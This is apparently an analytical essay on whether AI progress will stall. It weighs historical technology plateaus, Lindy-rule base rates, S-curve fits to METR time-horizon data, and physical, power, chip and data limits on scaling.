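In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis measured the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and monitors. They found no general tendency to follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, often more than once. Someone who mistook a flat period for the top of an S-curve would therefore often have given up on a technology before it improved again.

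In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) extended the earlier data to 25 technologies in six markets, covering 804 technology-years. Their model predicts the size of each step and the wait before it, and its forecasts were better than those of the alternatives they tested, including exponential growth and several S-curves. They also found that recent technologies improve faster than old ones, and that steps become smaller and waits longer as more technologies compete in a market. If newer technologies behave differently, a hazard rate based mostly on twentieth-century data may not suit AI.

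By contrast, Christopher Magee and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance* that a constant percentage improvement per year fitted the data fairly well in all 28 fields of technology they studied. The rates ranged from about 3% to 65% a year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) estimated from patent citations that more than 80% of 1,757 fields improve by less than 25% a year.

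Sood and Tellis followed individual technologies, such as inkjet printing, while Magee's team combined successive designs that did the same job. Stacked S-curves would produce both results, because each design would go through a flat stretch while the field as a whole improved fairly steadily.

A good exponential fit can also hide a stall. Magee and colleagues measured fit by r², the share of the variation in the logarithm of performance that a straight line accounts for, and every field scored above 0.7. But a technology that improves at a constant exponential rate for 20 years and then not at all for 20 has an r² of 0.8. Their result shows that exponential growth summarizes long periods well, but it doesn't rule out long plateaus within them.

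### How well extrapolation predicts

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, many of them chemicals. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available then and compared the forecasts with later costs. The best formula was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well, because production usually grew exponentially.

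The two formulas give different forecasts once production stops growing. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has been growing by 26% a year, which doubles the cumulative total every three years. If annual production then stays constant, the next three doublings take about four, nine and seventeen years. On a graph of cost against time, the technology appears to be reaching its limit, although each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%.

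Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, estimated how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that each year's change is the average change plus a random amount. If the random amounts are independent, the typical error when forecasting τ years ahead from m yearly changes is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

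where K is the typical size of the yearly random amount. The first term under the square root reflects future surprises, and the second reflects uncertainty about the trend itself. With K at 0.15 and seven years of data, a five-year forecast has a typical error of 0.44, or a factor of about 1.6. Twenty years of data would reduce the factor only to about 1.5. In practice the yearly amounts were correlated, which made the errors larger.

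Farmer and Lafond found that this method described past forecast errors well, so extrapolation has some predictive value, at least for costs. But in their model, a slow decade is just a run of unfavourable years, so the model cannot give the probability that a trend has ended. They also based their main results on the 53 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen.

In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates from recent values. They used both to forecast the number of research papers in a range of technical fields. S-curves were about as accurate as ARIMA for most fields, but their errors were about a hundred times larger for a few emerging technologies. The number of papers measures interest in a technology rather than its performance, but early performance data reveal just as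 little about where an S-curve will level off.

### Why these samples are not random

Heninger took some of his series from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal, *Patterns of Technological Innovation*. Most of the rest come from the project that Grace describes, in which AI Impacts searched 37 trends for sudden jumps. Korzekwa, who worked on it, says that the public suggested many of the candidates and that the researchers favoured technologies with clear metrics. A search for jumps tends to find metrics that are flat between jumps, which probably makes plateaus look more common than they are in technology generally.

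Other biases make stalls look rarer. People compile 50-year data series for technologies that became important, so a technology that improved for four years and then failed is unlikely to be included. The shortest period of progress in Heninger's data is five years, and a shorter one would be hard to see on a graph that covers a century. The recent growth in AI has lasted about seven years, which is close to that minimum.

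A single eccentric project can also create a plateau in a series of records. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace found that it ran at a loss for years, and that shipbuilders apparently took four decades to exceed its size. A graph of the largest ship would show a 40-year stall, even though ordinary ships kept growing. Korzekwa leaves many ship and building records out of his study of major advances because they came mostly from someone's wish to build something large.

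Nobody has measured how much these biases offset each other. A better study would pick technologies that were improving quickly in, say, 1950, without regard to what happened next, and track all of them.

### A hazard rate from the AI Impacts data

Twenty-three periods of progress averaging 20 years make 460 years of progress. Eighteen of those periods ended in a plateau, and the other five were still under way when the data ended. The hazard rate is therefore 18/460, or 3.9% a year. If it is the same every year, the chance of a stop within t years is

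1 − e^(−0.039t)

which is 7.5% for two years, 18% for five and 32% for ten. Leaving out the two slowdowns in accelerators lowers the five-year figure to 16%.

These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 18 stops. If the stops were independent, the 95% range would be about 2.3% to 6.2% a year for the hazard rate and 11% to 27% for the chance of a stop within five years. The stops cluster around the Second World War, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

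The assumption that a trend is equally likely to stop in any year is also doubtful. New trends may be more likely to stop than old ones, in which case the average rate is too low for AI. Progress may also use up a fixed stock of improvements. The chance of stopping would then apply to each doubling of performance rather than each year, making an early stop more likely for a trend as fast as AI's.

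### The Lindy rule

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians are supposed to have discussed how long each other's careers would last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott gave the idea a mathematical form in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. If so, it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

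The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let T be the age of a trend and L its eventual total length. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in its life, then T/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, or in other words if T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

t / (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again.

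To apply the formula to one trend of known age, a forecaster must also assume that a lifetime of 1 to 10 years was as likely in advance as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. This treats the forecaster as knowing nothing about how long such things last, which is often false. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet Gott that certain dogs more than ten years old would die before doubling their age. Gott declined the bets, although the formula gives each dog an even chance. The formula leaves out what people know about how long dogs live, which a forecaster should use.

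For AI, the answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Stop within two years | Stop within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2017, one date that Astral Codex Ten suggests | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, when METR's long-run trend begins | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, when the time horizon began to grow faster | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

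Astral Codex Ten states the rule both as an average and as a median, and the two versions give different probabilities. Under the formula above, the median remaining life is T, but the average is infinite because a few trends would last extremely long. The simplest formula that makes the average equal T is 1 − (T/(T + t))². With T at seven years, that gives a 40% chance of a stop within two years and 66% within five.

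A more basic choice is whether to measure age in years or by something else, such as money spent. Spending on AI chips has been growing by about 70% a year, so cumulative spending doubles about every 16 months. If the rule used spending, it would give AI an even chance of stalling within that time. But this version would have failed badly for solar power. Cumulative capacity doubled more than 11 times between 2000 and 2025, and panels became far cheaper despite a pause in the mid-2000s. The rule would have put the chance that progress would last that long at less than one in 2,000.

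AI has had seven years of progress, so the standard Lindy formula gives it a hazard rate of 1/7, or 14% a year. This rate falls as the trend ages and would match the AI Impacts rate after about 26 years. We can't tell from Heninger's averages which pattern is right. If periods of progress followed the Lindy formula, with a minimum of 5 years and a cap of 78, they would average about 19 years, close to the 20 he found.

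The 18% estimate draws on other technologies but largely misses short-lived trends, while the 42% estimate does not account for other technologies. Before considering anything specific to AI, a reasonable forecast for a stall five years ahead might fall between the two.

### Alexander on the burden of proof

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used the Lindy rule to argue that people who predict a stall in AI owe an explanation. In his view, if they claim to understand what drives AI, they should have a model that covers data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, and be able to say where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a mystery instead, they should accept the Lindy rule as a default.

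He supports this with forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, including those for solar power and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would flatten out. The examples show that experts often make this mistake, but he collected them because they were mistakes. Someone could also list cases where people expected progress that didn't come, such as the roadmap that projected 29-gigahertz processors and the airlines that took options on 74 Concordes.

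The argument is strong against a confident claim that AI is about to stall, but it does not establish that continued progress is a safe assumption. This is because Alexander's recommended rule gives a 42% chance that progress stops within five years and only a 26% chance that it continues for another 20. A sceptic who put the chance of a stall by 2031 at 40% would have met Alexander's demand.

He says the forecast should depend on the time since a trend last changed shape. The time horizon appears to have started growing faster in 2024. If that counts as a change, his rule gives an even chance of another change within two years, though that could be a further acceleration rather than a stall.

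Sceptics can also object that people know more about AI than the rule assumes. For example, AI developers use more money, electricity and chips every year, and all three are finite. Alexander accepts that such knowledge should replace the default. Data centres already under construction make an early stop less likely than the rule suggests, but the rising cost of each further step may make a later stop more likely.

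The Lindy rule is most useful for claims about a particular level of ability. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to a working month would take about two years at one doubling every seven months. The Lindy rule gives a 22% chance that the trend stops first, and the AI Impacts hazard rate gives 7.5%. Reaching a working year would take about four years at that pace, and the chances of the trend stopping first are 37% and 15%, respectively. These base rates do not support confidence that AI will reach neither level, so anyone who is confident of that needs evidence about AI itself.

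## S-curves fitted to AI progress

If AI were close to a stall, growth in its measured performance might already be slowing. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve that had passed its inflection point. Their curve has a ceiling of about three hours and 20 minutes. METR's estimates have since reached 16 hours, but are now much less certain because METR ran short of tasks that the best models fail.

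### A single curve and a two-part curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best available when it came out, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. Kwa and colleagues had concluded from earlier data that an S-curve would not reach its inflection point until far in the future.

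They also offered an explanation. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Ge and colleagues therefore fitted a two-part curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate logistic curve over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

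A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, so under the two-part curve the horizon could never quadruple after June 2026. It would probably rise much less, because base ability would already be near its ceiling. The curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

### The theorem about staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves can grow very fast for a long time before it stops. They multiply k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of one and with inflection points spaced α apart:

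f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time, and α is at least 2. The relative growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' relative growth rates. Each factor grows at a rate close to one before its inflection point and close to zero after it. With three factors, the product grows at a rate of about three until the first factor flattens, then about two, then about one, and then hardly at all. After the last inflection point, f stays above a quarter of its ceiling.

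Growth is therefore exponential only at the start. It slows each time a factor flattens, so a graph of f on a logarithmic scale bends downwards long before growth ends. METR's graph, however, bent upwards after 2024. The two-part curve can reproduce this because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning model, but the theorem has no such switch.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of factors. If researchers keep adding new ones, growth need not stop, as with stacked S-curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will. The theorem shows that past rapid growth is compatible with a plateau soon, but it gives no reason to expect one.

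### Errors measured in minutes

METR had estimated horizons of about 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The single curve must pass near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues had used errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes makes the fit depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon is 16 minutes, while a 10% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon is 24 seconds. After squaring, the first error counts about 1,600 times as much as the second, but in logarithms the two would count equally.

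The early models therefore hardly constrain the curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes 100 in June 2025 and 162 that November must have doubled about every 11 weeks at first. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of ten seconds, about 25 times too short. Missing GPT-4 by that much adds only one to the mean squared error, which Ge and colleagues report as 27.

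They report a mean squared error of 340 for METR's exponential. Most of it probably comes from models that did better than the exponential predicted. If the horizon was 50 minutes in February 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would have been 59 minutes when o3 came out, 85 for GPT-5 in August and 120 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured 92, 137 and 162. Those three gaps alone would produce an error of about 370. The S-curve fitted better largely because it was steep enough to match the acceleration, which is poor evidence that growth was about to slow. The flattening depended heavily on the last step, from 137 to 162 minutes in three and a half months.

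Giving recent models more weight is reasonable if the aim is to predict the next few models. But METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the time horizon, often a factor of two either way, so minimizing squared errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain estimates.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was also unfair in other ways. It tested each curve on the same 15 models used to fit it, and the S-curve has three adjustable constants while the exponential has two. The two-part curve, which had an error of 204, was fitted to the results of individual tasks, so the fitting did not directly minimise the error used to judge it. For the same reason, a flexible spline, which can bend to follow almost any trend, had an error of 512, worse than METR's exponential.

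### Models that passed the ceiling

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR published this estimate in December 2025, before the paper appeared, and used the same tasks as for the 15 models. The 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours, so the result alone did not rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

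Later figures come from a different set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at roughly 5.2 hours on the new set.

| Model | Horizon | Tasks | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
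|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | Original | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Original | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | New | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | New | 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | At least 16 h | New | At least 3.1 |

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end roughly matches the adjusted ceiling, but three models in a row exceeded that ceiling by growing margins, which makes the single curve very unlikely to be right.

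The two-part curve also predicted poorly. METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, reaches a little over four hours in July 2026, and the two-part curve gives about the same figure. Even after adding 56% for the new tasks, both are far below what METR had already measured that spring.

### What the paper got right

These results count against one ceiling, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours would fit most of the same data and still level off eventually. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The long-run exponential did turn out to be fragile, but its forecasts were too low.

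*Position*, the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which drops the original's question mark. Its abstract still repeats the modest aim. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a list of misplaced S-curves, ahead of the forecasts for solar power and birth rates. This is a fair criticism of the single curve, but it overlooks the paper's modest aim.

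An independent analysis supports the more modest claim. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It fits four growth curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fit about equally well. The horizon reaches a month of work around September 2028 if growth is exponential and around November 2027 under one form of faster-than-exponential growth, but it almost never reaches a month if growth levels off.

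### When the tests run out

The curve that METR fits to each model's results has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit needs plenty of tasks on both sides of h. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, almost any large h will fit. Anyone who plotted "at least 16 hours" for each later model would see a plateau even if each model were twice as good as the one before.

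Near that limit, the estimate depends on details that have little to do with long tasks. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is 12 hours on all tasks but 7 on the unpublished ones, and most of that gap comes from five machine-learning research tasks on which it did unusually well.

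The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR has to estimate many of them without a successful human attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons equally raises or lowers the whole line without bending it. A bias that grows with task length could bend the line, for example if METR had hired stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

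Scores on tests marked as percentages flatten near 100% even if models keep improving at a constant rate. If a model fails 40% of the questions and each new version halves the failures, the scores are 60, 80, 90, 95 and 97.5%, and the gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. Karnofsky (2025) wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it had become hard to create a durable test at all.

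Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks are far from exhausted if a model must succeed 80% of the time. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so it could double five times before reaching 16 hours. But the 80% figure depends even more on the statistical method than the 50% figure does. For what was probably the same model on the new tasks, METR estimated 42 minutes, and the analysis of four growth shapes gave about five minutes.

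METR has also written harder tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that growth remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI progress could therefore stall or slow sharply on work that is hard to check, even while METR's main graph continues to rise.

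OpenAI's AI agents still have much room to improve on tasks from the company's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

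These success rates are much lower than METR's horizons would lead us to expect. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between performance on real work and forecasts based on METR's graph is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. His evidence supports slower progress on real work, but not a plateau.

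### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so harder tests can keep measuring progress after models reach full marks on easier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores about 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) about 150. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a stall would flatten either graph.

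Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested growth curves more fairly than Ge and colleagues did. It fitted each curve to early data only, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best described the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The lines for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the others.

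A fourth index, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI found no slowdown, but its eight candidates did not include an S-curve, so it did not test the explanation that Ge and colleagues had proposed.

More recent data is also evidence against a plateau. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's blog post on METR's November study of Anthropic, reports that the ECI scores of the company's models had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (interval 1.3 to 3 times). This estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi accepts that the data for public models alone could instead show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Marcus cites a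 graph on which even that model is close to the earlier trend. Zvi and Marcus disagree about whether progress has accelerated, but neither reading shows it slowing.

### Past slowdowns in AI

The AI winters, in the mid-1970s and from about 1987 into the early 1990s, were mainly collapses in funding and confidence. Governments and companies cut their spending on AI research after it failed to meet expectations. No broad index of AI performance covers those decades, but chess programs improved through both winters. One won the Minnesota Open in 1977, another earned the American master title in 1983, and a third beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. Faster computers contributed to these gains, so chess may not represent the rest of AI.

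Measured progress has stalled in narrower fields. In 2013, Ross Girshick and colleagues wrote that scores on the standard test for finding objects in photographs had plateaued for several years. Their program, which used a neural network, beat the previous best score by more than 30%. Error rates in recognising recorded telephone conversations also changed little for much of the 2000s, until neural networks reduced them sharply. In both cases, progress resumed with a different approach from the one that had stalled.

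In November 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that making models bigger no longer improved them in proportion, and TIME notes press reports of similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Some newspapers concluded that AI was slowing down. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, which raised scores on several of the hardest tests by more than ten percentage points. The time horizon also kept rising, from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to more than two hours in August.

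The doubters may still have been right that gains from larger training runs had levelled off, even though AI as a whole kept improving. The two-part curve puts the inflection point for base ability in the same month as Sutskever's remarks, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. However, Epoch AI's results for models without reasoning still fit a steady upward line, though a less steep one. A better test would measure base models before any reasoning training. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has now published data on how well its base models predict text over time.

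Gains in reasoning could level off next. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, took up a large share of computing budgets. If a developer devotes 1% of its computing budget to this training and increases the amount tenfold each year, the training takes up the entire budget after two years. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Unlike a fitted curve, this forecast is based on a specific input running out, and it includes a rough date.

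### Waiting for a new paradigm

If the present approach levels off, the length of the stall will depend on how soon researchers find another approach. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that large language models, which power today's chatbots, will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Ge and colleagues add that frequent breakthroughs in the past decade do not guarantee more.

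In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander replies that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, one could come soon. Researchers invented the transformer, the design that language models use, in 2017. Nine years have passed since then, so the Lindy rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within the next nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

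This is a good answer to anyone who treats AGI as too distant to matter, but it does not rule out a long gap. Suppose language models stop improving in three years. By the same rule, there is a 75% chance that no successor as important as the transformer will have arrived by then. In that case, the transformer would be 12 years old, so the median further wait would be 12 years. Alexander expects faster progress than this because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI may help them.

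He also argues that a successor would start where language models left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. He thinks AI companies already know of many alternatives and would need only a few months to find one that worked. The arrival of reasoning models supports him, since researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022 and the horizon never stopped growing.

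However, reasoning models extended language models, whereas LeCun and Marcus expect something to replace them. Past replacements took very different amounts of time. Chipmakers sold processors with several cores within a year of giving up on higher clock speeds, because they already knew how to build them. The record for light intensity stood for 19 years after 1976. Alexander thinks AI companies will not risk money on new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If so, they could have computing power ready for a successor but few well-tested candidates. The time needed to replace language models would then depend heavily on what researchers elsewhere had already made work on a small scale.

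## Which causes of past stalls apply to AI

Wall sockets, steel, power stations, aircraft and processors stalled for different reasons, and only some of those reasons could affect AI.

| Technology and metric | Start of the stall | Main cause | Did progress resume? | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall sockets: the design itself (no obvious metric) | About 1950 | Installed base, and little to gain from a better socket | No | Appliances, chargers and safety |
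| Structural steel: minimum strength of ordinary grades | Never rose fast; flat from 1963 | Sag, toughness and cost made extra strength less useful | One jump of 39% around 2000 | Tower design, concrete and carbon fibre |
| Steam power stations: average US efficiency | About 1960 | Hotter steam cost more than the fuel it saved | Yes, in combined-cycle plants by the early 1990s | Steam plants in Europe and Japan |
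| Aircraft: airliner speed and the speed record | About 1960 for airliners, 1965 for the record | Fuel, heat and noise, and few people willing to pay for speed | No | Fuel use, range, fares and safety |
| Processors: clock speed | 2004 | Voltage could not fall further, so faster chips ran too hot | Hardly, with a 60% rise in 20 years | Calculations per second and per dollar |

Engineers could have gone further in all five cases. They designed a better socket, drew steel wire eight times as strong as ordinary beams and ran a processor at 9 GHz, but most customers would not pay for them. Physics mattered mainly because it made each further step more expensive than the last, except with the socket, where the only obstacle was the cost of replacing the old ones.

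The cases differ most in whether other designs took over after the stall. They did in power generation and computing, because power companies still wanted cheaper electricity and computer buyers still wanted more calculations. Airlines had no comparable reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

AI Impacts suggests that progress may also plateau when engineers perfect a basic design and have to wait for a new one, when a technology outgrows the system it belongs to, or when researchers move to other work. Regulation can stop progress too.

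### Physical limits

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 uses roughly 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase some 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Each operation involves only a few dozen bits of input and output, so the chip's energy use is still far above this limit.

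The limit for today's type of chip is closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those then on sale. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach that limit around 2039. As with the steam cycle, a different design might then go further.

These are limits on computation. To derive a ceiling on ability, a forecaster would also need a formula that relates computation to ability, and nobody has one. The nearest thing is a scaling law, which relates a model's errors to its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

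L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, so L approaches 1.69 but never falls below it. A later analysis of the same experiments estimated this minimum at about 1.82.

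The formula gives an error of 1.94 for DeepMind's best model in 2022, which had 70 billion adjustable values and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's minimum error is only 13% lower. But AI has become far more capable since 2022, so a small reduction in error can accompany a large gain in ability. The minimum reflects how unpredictable human writing is. A model that reached it would predict text as well as anything could, including the next line of a proof or the result of an experiment, and nobody knows how capable such a model would be.

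Some tasks have limits. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, extending the forecast by ten days would require measurements 32 times as accurate, however clever the forecaster. Nobody has found a comparable limit for the software tasks that METR uses.

The human brain also shows that physics permits at least human-level ability. It runs on about 20 watts, compared with 700 for one H100 GPU. Today's training methods may not be able to reach that level of ability, though.

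### Chips, electricity and data

The supply of chips is a more immediate concern. Suleyman says the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, but Epoch AI finds that the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continue, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training run will double every year. A run that used 5% of them today would need all of them in a little over four years. Developers could use fewer chips by training for longer, but a model that takes two years to train may be out of date when it is finished.

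In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI estimated that electricity would limit the largest training run possible in 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Chip production would allow a run roughly four times as large, and data would allow a larger one still. A developer who starts with a run of 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and multiplies it by five every year would reach the electricity limit in a little over three years, after which training runs could grow only as fast as the power supply.

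*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, estimates that AI data centres in the United States have a power capacity of about 5 gigawatts. It projects more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, roughly a tenth of the country's average electricity use, which would require growth of nearly 60% a year. If capacity grew by 80% a year, the rate implied by recent chip sales, it would match the country's current average electricity use by about 2033.

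AI companies can afford to pay much more for electricity than they do. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion, including chips, and lasts five years, so that it costs $8 billion a year. Running it at full power for a year uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at $60 each. Doubling the price of electricity would raise total costs by only about 6%. A power company in the 1960s had to recover the cost of hotter steam from its fuel savings, but an AI company can pay extra for gas turbines, batteries or remote sites. Getting power quickly is harder than paying for it, because manufacturers can't supply enough turbines and new grid connections often take years.

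Construction delays are already affecting spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Memory chips are also scarce, and Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's investment budget to their rising price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Part of the growth in spending therefore buys no additional computing power.

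Written text may be the first input to AI training to run out. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets double every year from there, they will reach about 300 trillion in 2028.

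Developers have several ways to continue improving models if human text runs short. Experiments in 2023 found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as having that much new text, which would allow two more doublings of training data. Developers can also use video, or text written by other models. In the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, a model generates its own attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. This works best when answers are easy to check, so a shortage of human text could slow progress in history or management more than in programming.

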